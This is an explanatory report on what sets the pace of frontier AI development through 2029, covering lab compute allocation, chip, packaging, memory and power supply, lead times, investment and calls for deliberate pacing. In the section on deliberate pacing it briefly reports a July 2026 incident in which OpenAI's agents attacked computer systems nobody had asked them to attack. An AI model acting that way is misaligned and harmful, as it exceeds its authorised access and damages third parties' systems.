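# Compute scarcity, market forces and the pace of frontier AI development

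## What sets the pace of AI development, and why the question matters now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies, or labs, that build them. In December 2026 the labs with the most computing power include OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta, and SpaceXAI (the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX). Their models have improved quickly for several years, helped by a steep rise in computing power. People who follow the industry disagree about what will determine the pace of improvement through the end of 2029. Some point to the supply of chips and electricity, some to money and competition, and some to deliberate decisions by companies or governments.

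### Compute and what a lab does with it

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run AI. It comes from specialized chips housed by the thousands in data centers. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would match their peak speed. They also measure data centers by the electricity they can draw, in gigawatts (GW). Newer chips do more work per watt, so computing power can grow faster than electricity use. OpenAI's data centers drew about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Their power draw roughly tripled each year, while their computing power grew closer to fourfold each year, to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to an estimate in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research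 group that tracks the resources behind AI models.

A lab uses compute in four main ways. The best known is training, which produces the model. A frontier training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

AI labs use more compute on experiments than on the final training runs of the models they release. Researchers try new methods at small scale, generate artificial data and train models that never reach the public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final runs for models it released. The shares were 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. Three companies are a small sample, but these estimates suggest that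 a lab short of compute could often still train its next big model, and would save compute by testing fewer ideas beforehand.

Running a finished model is called inference. Most of what the public sees of AI is inference for customers, such as a chatbot answering a question. Lennart Heim, an AI policy specialist, told Scientific American that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to 100 times the compute.

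Labs also run models for their own use. AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks such as writing and testing code, now do part of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day in October, at the prices a customer would pay, up 62% in a month. This use is technically inference, but it contributes to the next model, as training and experiments do. Heim prefers to divide compute into research and serving, rather than training and inference, because people need to test ideas. Under that division, the agents' work on new models would count as research.

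Labs rarely publish how they divide their compute between research and serving customers. Anthropic came closest in October 2026, when it filed the prospectus for its stock market listing. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the filing that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. Epoch AI, working from reported figures, estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was nearer to half research and half inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates smaller uses with an invented example of a full disclosure, in which 4% of compute runs monitors that watch for misuse, 4% goes to research that does not make models more capable, such as safety work, and 7% sits idle.

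All these uses draw on the same machines. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic used a large fleet of Amazon's chips mostly to serve customers, switched some to training in the evening, and paused training when customers came back in the morning. More compute for one purpose means less for another until new machines arrive. Anthropic says its current supply depends on purchases it made 12 to 18 months earlier.

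### Better models and wider use

The pace of frontier capability is the rate at which the best models improve, while the pace of adoption is the rate at which people and businesses put AI to use. A shortage of compute can slow one while barely affecting the other, so it matters which of them a given warning is about. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads the AI Studio product at Google, wrote in February 2026 that compute would be the "rate limit" on AI's impact in the economy and society, as PC Gamer reported in *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead* (2026). His claim is about adoption, and it could be right even if the best models inside the labs kept improving at full speed.

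There is some evidence that demand for compute is outgrowing supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grows about 3.4-fold. The demand figure is based on rough proxies, such as the volume of text that Google's products process. If the trends hold, Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper ones, which are improving quickly. These changes would slow frontier development only if labs moved compute from research to serving users.

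The opposite case, in which capability nearly stops advancing while adoption continues, is also possible. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a rule that would require American labs to spend all their compute on outside customers. Training of new frontier models would stop, but people would keep using the existing ones, probably in greater numbers. Some progress would continue because staff could still find cheaper ways to run those models.

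Over a longer period, a lab's research depends partly on its customers, because their payments help buy next year's chips. A lab that favors research over serving customers for too long may therefore end up with less compute for both.

### Binding constraints

A data center needs several inputs at once, and having plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another. Suppose a company can get enough processors for 10 GW of data centers, enough high-bandwidth memory for 8 GW (this is the stacked memory that sits beside a processor and feeds it data), and enough electric power for 6 GW. It can run 6 GW:

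capacity = min(10, 8, 6) = 6

Power is the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage currently limits output. If the company doubles its processors to 20 GW, it can still run only 6 GW. If it finds another 3 GW of power, it gains only 2 GW, because it has enough memory for only 8 GW. Reports of scarce chips and reports of scarce power can therefore both be accurate, if they cover different companies or were written a few months apart. Easing a widely reported shortage may also add less capacity than the amount of new supply suggests.

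Today's bottleneck can also differ from the one that matters over several years. In Epoch AI's model of inference, memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor, currently limits much of the work on long tasks. But the world's memory bandwidth is growing about 4.1-fold a year, while its processing speed is growing only about 3.4-fold. If both trends continue, processing speed will become the bottleneck, and its slower growth will then limit inference.

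A data center with no electricity produces nothing, but a research lab with less compute can rely more on good ideas or better tools. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute, which implies that agents can substitute for compute to some degree. How far this substitution can go is a central uncertainty. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that compute could become a more important limit as agents clear other obstacles to research.

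### Three answers

The pace of AI development depends first on physical supply. Even with ample money, a chip factory can't be built in a few months, and the companies that own such factories have reason to be careful. Heim gives the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A new plant that stands partly empty could ruin TSMC, so it is wary of its customers' most ambitious forecasts. Makers of gas turbines are similarly cautious after a decade of flat sales. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* cites an analyst who says that by the spring of 2026 there were too few chips to fill the data centers then under construction.

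A worldwide shortage of compute need not mean a shortage at the frontier labs, though. The five labs at the top of this section had about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the sum of Epoch AI's median estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total in operation worldwide at around 16 million. A lab with enough money can therefore outbid everyone else and, for a while, grow faster than the world's supply. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share grows by a third each year, reaching 40% in about two and a half years and passing 80% within five. Their growth would have to slow toward that of the whole industry well before they owned everything, so the supply argument is stronger for 2029 than for 2027.

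Others expect market forces to set the pace, but these include at least three pressures. Investors and lenders may become less willing to fund AI development. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*, describes growing fear and exasperation among the boom's lenders. Customers may also not buy enough. Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that its yearly revenue must also reach the hundreds of billions to recoup that. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. Competition, by contrast, mostly speeds development up. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic as the most important force on the industry's course. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its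 S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Market forces can therefore speed up and slow down development at the same time, so a claim that they will set the pace also needs to specify which pressure will prevail.

The third answer is that companies or governments decide the pace. A company can hold back a training run, and a government can order all companies to do so. Deliberately choosing how fast capabilities grow, as distinct from stopping altogether, is usually called pacing. It has already happened on a small scale, when OpenAI paused some of its training work after a July 2026 incident in which its agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies have signed an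 open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. Competition again makes this difficult. Mowshowitz's reading is that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

These answers overlap because the forces they describe affect one another. A physical shortage raises prices. The rent for an H100 rose by about 30% between November 2025 and the following spring, although the chip was several years old, because customers who could not get newer ones settled for it. Higher rents push out the buyers who value compute least and give suppliers a reason to build. Governments can also create shortages. Maine's legislature voted in April 2026 to ban large new data centers temporarily, and only the governor's veto stopped it. By one count that Hindustan Times reports, local opposition and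 lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion worth of American projects in 2025. US restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China create scarcity deliberately, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei supports them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A decision to slow down has to work through the same inputs as an accidental shortage. Larsen and Dean argue that any measure that really slows development must either reduce an input, such as compute or labor, or make the lab use its inputs less efficiently.

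It is hard to tell from outside which force sets the pace. In August 2026 the frontier seemed to pause for a few weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, listed the current explanations, which were that the labs were afraid of what they had built, wanted to rein in their spending before going public, or had run out of compute. Any of these would lead to fewer releases, so the release schedule can't show which is right. Telling them apart requires knowing what a lab would do with another gigawatt of computing capacity. If it would speed up development, it is short of compute, but if it would leave the extra capacity to its customers, it has chosen its pace.

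The question became pressing in 2026 because forced and deliberate slowdowns both became prospects at the same time. Labs rationed compute among their customers through much of the year. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in capability, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. The debate continued in December, when Mowshowitz (2026) discussed Amodei's sequel in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If scarce chips or nervous lenders are about to slow frontier development anyway, a deliberate limit may add little and require little sacrifice. If they will slow only the customers, frontier development will continue at the same pace unless someone chooses to slow it.

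Which of these is nearer the truth depends on a chain of causes. Money from investors and customers buys chips, as fast as factories and power lines allow. The chips go to the labs that can pay for them, and each lab divides its compute between customers and research. The research produces new capabilities, at a rate that may change as AI takes over more of the work. Companies and governments can intervene at any of these points, and how much they would have to do depends on how much the earlier steps already limit the pace.

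## How fast the supply of chips and data centers can grow

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone can use it. TSMC prints the processor's circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A packaging plant then joins the processor to stacks of memory from another supplier. The finished chips go into servers in a data center, which needs a steady supply of electricity. In late 2026, supply is tightest in the stages that produce the chip, and memory looks tightest. Shortages of buildings and power delay particular projects more than they limit the world's total computing capacity.

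### Processors

Chipmakers label each generation of their technology by a size in nanometers (nm), and the newest, 3nm and 2nm, fit the most computing power on a wafer. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI processors but rely on TSMC to make them. "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories," a market analyst says in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

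TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that a new chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build and that there are "no shortcuts", Hindustan Times reported. Some capacity will arrive sooner because TSMC is converting 5nm equipment to 3nm production. The company plans to open new 3nm fabs in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and in Japan and again in Taiwan in 2028, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of its October earnings call published by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

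Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported that customers could not get enough 3nm or 2nm capacity in the third quarter of 2026, and that Nvidia and Apple held most of the available capacity. TSMC expects 2027 to be tighter still. According to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, on the Korean news site iNews24, TSMC reached that view after checking its customers' finances, data center projects and access to power, and it sent its own staff to the United States to look. These checks are better evidence of demand than orders alone, because they exclude chips that customers could not install or power. But TSMC was also reassuring investors on a day when Asian chip shares were falling.

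Fabs depend on their own suppliers, the most important of which is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, expects ASML to be the main limit on compute by 2030.

### Packaging

A processor needs fast access to data, so it has to sit very close to its memory. TSMC joins the two using a method called CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate). Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation that now dominates its sales, combines two large processors with eight stacks of memory.

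TSMC could package about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and aims for 227,000 in 2027, according to industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Chen (2026) reported a similar figure for 2027 in July, in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. A new packaging plant takes two to three years to build, but tools for an existing one arrive in about seven to nine months. TSMC can therefore expand packaging faster than it can expand wafer production.

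Packaging was still in short supply in the autumn of 2026. Doubling the number of wafers may not double the number of chips, because Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, will probably need larger and more complex packages. Testing is also tying up equipment for longer. Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as the generation before them, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. TSMC has hired GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, to produce one component of the package, but production won't ramp up until the first half of 2028.

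### High-bandwidth memory

Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They build it by stacking layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. In October 2026 SK Hynix said its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). The company expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026).

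SK Hynix's customers are asking for more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. Some of them now plan to use stacks of eight layers instead of twelve, so that the limited supply can equip more processors. Both points come from the company's earnings call, as relayed in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), which also cites press reports that Nvidia is one of these customers. A chip designer has little reason to accept a weaker product unless the scarce part limits how many it can ship, so the planned switch to shorter stacks is the strongest sign that memory is the binding constraint on new AI chips. Chuang (2026) had already reached that conclusion in July, in *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck. Memory is*.

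New plants will add less to the memory supply than you might expect from their number. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes more manufacturing work than ordinary memory, and SK Hynix says that finer circuits no longer raise output as much as they used to. One of SK Hynix's newer plants reaches full capacity at the end of 2026, and the company is building another at Yongin.

### Data centers and local opposition

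The largest cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscalers, build most AI data centers, and specialist developers and some labs build others. A site for a hundred thousand chips or more usually takes one to two years to build. SpaceXAI finished its first Colossus data center, in Memphis, in 122 days, while Meta's much larger Hyperion project will take four to five years. Developers open big sites in phases, so part of the capacity comes into use before the whole site is finished.

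There is little sign that construction of the largest data centers has slowed. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. TSMC's staff reported that American projects were on track. In the spring, chips were scarcer than buildings to put them in.

Local opposition could change that. Residents object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use and damage to the environment. By the spring of 2026, more than ten other American states were considering measures like Maine's, and the backlash had spread to other countries, including Ireland and Brazil. On November 3, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood,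 North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

Opposition to data centers has probably had only a modest effect on total supply so far. The $156 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025 equals about a fifth of what the five largest builders plan to invest in 2026, and some of those projects will still go ahead, later or elsewhere. A state ban restricts supply more than a town's vote against one site because it removes many alternative sites at once. Large data centers take years to build, so most projects that fail now would have opened in 2028 or 2029, and the opposition may reduce supply more by then.

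### Electric power

AI chips worldwide needed more than 10 GW of power in January 2026, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated AI's power use at tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of New York State. Data centers draw power from the grid or, increasingly, generate their own. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

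Better chips slow the growth in electricity use only a little. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Nvidia's newer B300 draws 1,400 watts and counts as about 2.5 H100s, or roughly 550 watts per H100-equivalent. If adding B300s to a stock of H100s increased its computing capacity 2.6-fold in a year, its electricity use would still grow about 2.3-fold.

The power that cloud companies have under contract seems to be growing at nearly that pace. SK Hynix's finance chief said in October that it was rising by more than 100% a year. Patel argues that power will not stop the United States from expanding, and TSMC's inspections suggest the same. But contracted power may not be connected yet, and one late power line can leave a finished site without electricity. In late 2026, power limits some projects but probably not the world's supply of compute.

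### Lead times

The time from deciding to add capacity to having it in use is the lead time, and it grows with the size of the order. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long a lab would wait at different levels of investment:

| What the lab needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
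| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to an existing fab | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's figure for a new fab is longer than Wei's because it includes permits and other work before construction. From the top of the table to the bottom, investment rises 10,000-fold, or four tenfold increases, and the wait grows by four to five years, which gives Epoch AI's rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year.

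Longer lead times slow growth if investors want to see returns on one round of spending before they pay for the next. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI moved the date to about 2035 when it assumed that lead times would lengthen.

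The rule applies to a lab's total compute, so a lab could still keep enlarging its training runs for a year or two by giving them a bigger share. Builders can also beat the usual times, as Colossus showed. Epoch AI allowed that the effect might be only half as large. A lab with enough money can rent chips almost at once if a cloud company ordered them two years ago, but someone still had to place that order early.

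### How fast supply has grown

Growth figures for AI compute vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy the new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Nvidia's sales of H100s and the closely related H200 rose from about 57,000 in the first quarter of that year to 422,000 in the fourth. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was 3.3-fold a year because it fitted a single trend to all sales since 2022, combining the surge with the slower growth that followed.

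Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Nvidia was also between chip generations, and had booked no sales of Rubin, the next one, by July 2026. Shipments of Google's chips suggest that growth can still come in bursts. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, shipped about 65% more units in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Because the newer units were faster, the computing power in those shipments doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

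The total stock, which counts every chip sold to date, grew 2.6-fold in peak computing power in the year to mid-2026, slightly faster than quarterly sales. The stock's growth rate adjusts only gradually to a change in sales growth. For example, if sales over four years are 1, 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6 units, growing 2.5-fold each year, the running total is 1, 3.5, 9.75 and 25.4. That total grows 3.5-fold, then 2.8-fold, then 2.6-fold, approaching the growth rate of sales. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will soon grow at the same rate. The stock also includes chips still waiting for a building or a power connection, so it somewhat overstates the compute in use.

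The capacity to run AI agents grew much faster, 4.6-fold in the same year. Epoch AI estimates this capacity by calculating how many requests each chip could serve at once when a model works on a long task. In its test case, the model already holds 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones. This requires a lot of memory and fast links between chips, and Blackwell improved both far more than it improved peak speed. By this measure, a GB300, a top Blackwell chip, can do eight times the work of an H200. Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity for agents, according to the Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

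This faster growth is unlikely to last. Rubin, the successor to the GB300, should bring only about a 2.2-fold gain. The agent capacity of the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 was 3.3 times that of the chips sold a year earlier, already below the growth of the whole stock. The estimates also describe what the hardware could do in principle. When Epoch AI checked them against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output.

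Forecasts for the next few years often extend a single trend. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) counted about 20 million AI chips in use in August 2026 and projected about 200 million by the end of 2028, assuming the number doubles every nine months. Memory makers would then have to supply far more HBM in the same years for which SK Hynix says it is sold out.

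### Why suppliers expanded cautiously

Between 2024 and 2026, five hyperscalers tripled their combined capital spending, to more than $750 billion. About 50 of the largest makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers and cooling equipment raised theirs by only half, and planned to invest less than a third as much as the hyperscalers. TSMC spent about half of its revenue on new capacity in 2022 and about a third in 2026.

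TSMC's manufacturing capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year. AI compute could grow much faster because each new generation of chips provides more compute per wafer, and because AI has taken a larger share of the wafers. That share can't rise forever, so new fabs matter more over time.

Like TSMC, makers of memory, processors and packaging materials fear idle plants, so they usually wait for firm commitments from customers before building. Nvidia, Broadcom and the cloud companies signed large long-term orders only in late 2025 and early 2026. Construction takes two to three years, so most of the resulting output will arrive in 2028.

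Scarcity is also profitable. SK Hynix kept about 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit and plans to return about $75 billion to shareholders for 2026, according to The Standard's *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit* (2026). It intends to invest much more in 2027, but in stages. It will build the shells of new fabs early, open the clean rooms in phases and install equipment as demand allows, according to 권 and 박's *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판"* (2026). Once a shell is built, the company can add capacity sooner if demand holds or leave rooms empty if it doesn't.

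TSMC has become more willing to expand. By July 2026 its expected need for equipment had reached 1.9 times its original estimate, and it now has nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants under construction. Even so, in October it raised its sales forecast without changing its 2026 investment budget of $60 billion to $64 billion, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported. A shortage of chipmaking tools may explain part of this, since spending more would not get the tools delivered sooner.

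Elon Musk has proposed a giant chip plant called Terafab to reduce reliance on existing suppliers. It is unlikely to produce anything before 2028 and would need the same scarce tools those suppliers use. TSMC may end up managing the plant, since the two sides are discussing a partnership.

### Shortage or glut in 2028

Technology analysts Ben Bajarin and Jay Goldberg agreed on the podcast The Circuit in September 2026 that little new capacity can arrive before 2028, but disagreed about what will happen then. *AI瓶颈大辩论* (鲍, 2026) summarizes both cases.

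Bajarin expects 2027 to be perhaps the tightest year for supply in the history of the chip industry, because customers have booked the existing plants and the new ones will not be ready. In 2028 supply should nearly catch up, with demand still about 5% to 10% higher. Video, audio and long reasoning tasks will absorb most of the new output. Bajarin also thinks the shortage of factories and data centers limits the kind of overbuilding seen in railways, canals and 3G networks, where investors built far more than customers needed.

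Goldberg expects a glut, arguing that every chip boom in the past fifty years has ended with too many factories, although people in each one said that this time was different. TSMC, Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix are all expanding at once, and governments are subsidizing others, such as Intel. Customers who fear a shortage also order the same chips from two or three suppliers, then cancel the extra orders once deliveries speed up. In a glut, owners of expensive new fabs would cut prices to keep them busy, and margins such as Nvidia's, which exceed 70%, would collapse.

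Order books don't show whether requests for twice the available memory reflect a real shortage, double ordering or both. SK Hynix's customers pay deposits, which makes cancellation costly, but signed contracts cover only a little more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company counts the rest as sold because negotiations are well advanced.

The answer may also differ by stage of production. Packaging capacity is set to double in 2027 and several 3nm fabs are due to open by 2028, while SK Hynix expects memory to stay short until 2030. A surplus of processors therefore seems more plausible than a surplus of HBM. Since every AI chip needs both, a surplus of processors alone would lower prices but add few finished chips. If memory became plentiful too, the glut would hurt chipmakers and help any lab that still had money to spend. A shortage of chips would then no longer slow AI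 development, just as AI systems become more capable.

### Earlier forecasts

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that frontier training compute was still growing about fivefold a year, although forecasters had been predicting a slowdown for years. In 2022 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warned that a slowdown was imminent and might already have begun, because training was becoming too expensive, AI chips were scarce, and it was hard to coordinate so many processors on a single task. The largest models used 600,000 times more compute in 2020 than in 2012, which is about 5.3-fold growth a year, and CSET thought nobody could sustain that rate. The obstacles it identified were real, and two of them, money and chips, are central to the debate in 2026, but CSET underestimated how much companies would pay to overcome them.

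Azhar, Candelon and colleagues (2024) made the opposite mistake in *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power*, written for the research institute of the consulting firm BCG. They tested whether generative AI would outgrow the supply of chips, using demand assumptions they considered bullish, and concluded that it would need only about 34% of the AI computing power in the world's data centers by 2028, although they allowed that energy might run short.

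Azhar and colleagues' assumptions about agents turned out to be low. They expected each employee of a company that used agents to run one automated task a day, and each task to use about 2 million tokens by 2028. According to a figure cited by Epoch AI, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month of 2026, or about 24 million per person per day. Meta is far from typical, and most of those tokens were probably text that models read rather than wrote. But labs were rationing compute by early 2026. Azhar and colleagues could still be right about 2028 if Goldberg's glut arrives, though not for the reasons they gave.

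Epoch AI's own 2025 forecast that longer lead times would slow the growth of compute is harder to judge. Buyers do face long waits, and the waits for packaging tools grew in 2026. But chip sales have shown no clear slowdown since 2024, and OpenAI's data centers drew about three times as much power at the end of 2025 as a year earlier. Most of the predicted delay would occur at scales that labs have not reached, so the forecast could still come true by 2029. However, it assumes that investors wait for results before they commit more money, and some customers are already signing five-year contracts for memory without waiting.

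## How much money investors will commit

Companies have to pay for chips and data centers long before they earn revenue from them. Current customers cover part of the cost, and shareholders and lenders cover the rest. How much these investors provide depends on how much they expect customers to spend later.

### The revenue loop

A better model brings in customers. The revenue from them, and the prospect of more, attracts investors, whose money buys the compute for the next model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this loop in a formal model that can describe either a whole economy or a single company. In a whole economy, AI would have to raise GDP before the loop could fund more compute. A company needs only more revenue, so the loop can speed up progress at the labs even while AI's effect on GDP is small.

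Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, while its compute costs roughly quadrupled. As a share of revenue, those costs fell from 201% to 55%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it has to keep releasing them to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026).

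Labs order compute one to two years ahead, so they have to bet on revenue they don't have yet. Amodei explained the danger on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, from a base of roughly $10 billion. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion, and in theory the company could order compute to match. If it did, and revenue grew only fivefold a year, Anthropic would owe $1 trillion on revenue of $250 billion. Amodei said that even $800 billion of revenue would not save a company that had bought $1 trillion of compute. Anthropic therefore aims to buy only what it could afford in a 10th-percentile scenario, one it expects to beat nine times out of ten, according to The Decoder (2025).

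Because of this caution, Anthropic ordered less compute than it could have used. Its annualized revenue, which projects a recent period's sales over a full year, rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $81 billion in October, close to the pace Amodei had thought too risky to count on. The company has since made much larger commitments. Its agreements for compute, chips and data centers could cost up to $807 billion over the coming decade, though some are conditional. About $450 billion of this is for cloud computing, and Mowshowitz relays that Anthropic can't cancel most of it. If revenue fell short now, Anthropic would have to keep paying for capacity it didn't need.

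The loop can break in several places. The Bank of England said in July that investors' bets on AI will pay off only if businesses adopt it widely and profitably, builders complete the infrastructure, and finance remains easy to get, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). Supply delays can also limit spending. Microsoft invested about $45 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of the planned $50 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late, the Taiwanese news site UDN reported. More compute may also bring smaller improvements than it used to, in which case each improvement would cost more than the last.

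Labs must also cover two large expenses at once, research on future models and the infrastructure to serve today's customers, as Hsiao (2026) points out in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*. A coordinated slowdown would ease the financial strain, though Hsiao found no public evidence that cost had motivated the labs' calls for one.

### Capital spending

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $230 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI (2026). Over the first nine months of the year, their capex equaled 2.3% of US GDP, up from 1.33% in 2025. The Apollo program and the broadband boom that peaked in 2000 were both much smaller. The closest American precedent may be the railroad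 boom after the Civil War. The 2.3% figure includes some spending abroad but leaves out many other companies building in the United States.

The five companies' 2026 capex should total about $800 billion, and analysts expect more than $1 trillion in 2027. Past forecasts have been far too low. Analysts have raised their estimates for fiscal 2027 by an average of 183%, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade, according to Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026). Their estimate for Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose from $82 billion to $301 billion.

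Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for this spending out of their own earnings. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) found from company filings that the five companies spent $31.8 billion more in the third quarter than their operations generated, and that only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. Google's capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow for the first time in its 22 years as a public company.

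Bonds supply much of the difference. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Companies are also selling shares, and Meta set out to raise up to $95 billion that way. Companies also arrange billions of dollars of debt that they keep off their balance sheets, which helps protect their credit ratings. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reported that SpaceX made a $32 billion debt deal of this kind in November to get access to chips.

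A company that spends its own profits needs only the support of its managers and shareholders. A company that borrows also needs willing lenders, and it owes them interest whether or not the chips earn anything. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives a simple test of whether AI infrastructure pays for itself each year:

AI revenue ≥ capex ÷ useful life + running costs + cost of capital × capital invested

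Suppose a company invests $100 billion in a data center that lasts five years, costs $10 billion a year to run and has a cost of capital of 10%. To cover its costs, it needs $40 billion of revenue a year: $20 billion for depreciation, $10 billion for running costs and $10 billion for capital. If the cost of capital rises to 12%, it needs $42 billion. If the cost of capital stays at 10% but the chips become obsolete after three years, it needs $53 billion. Fast-aging chips therefore threaten returns more than moderately higher interest rates do.

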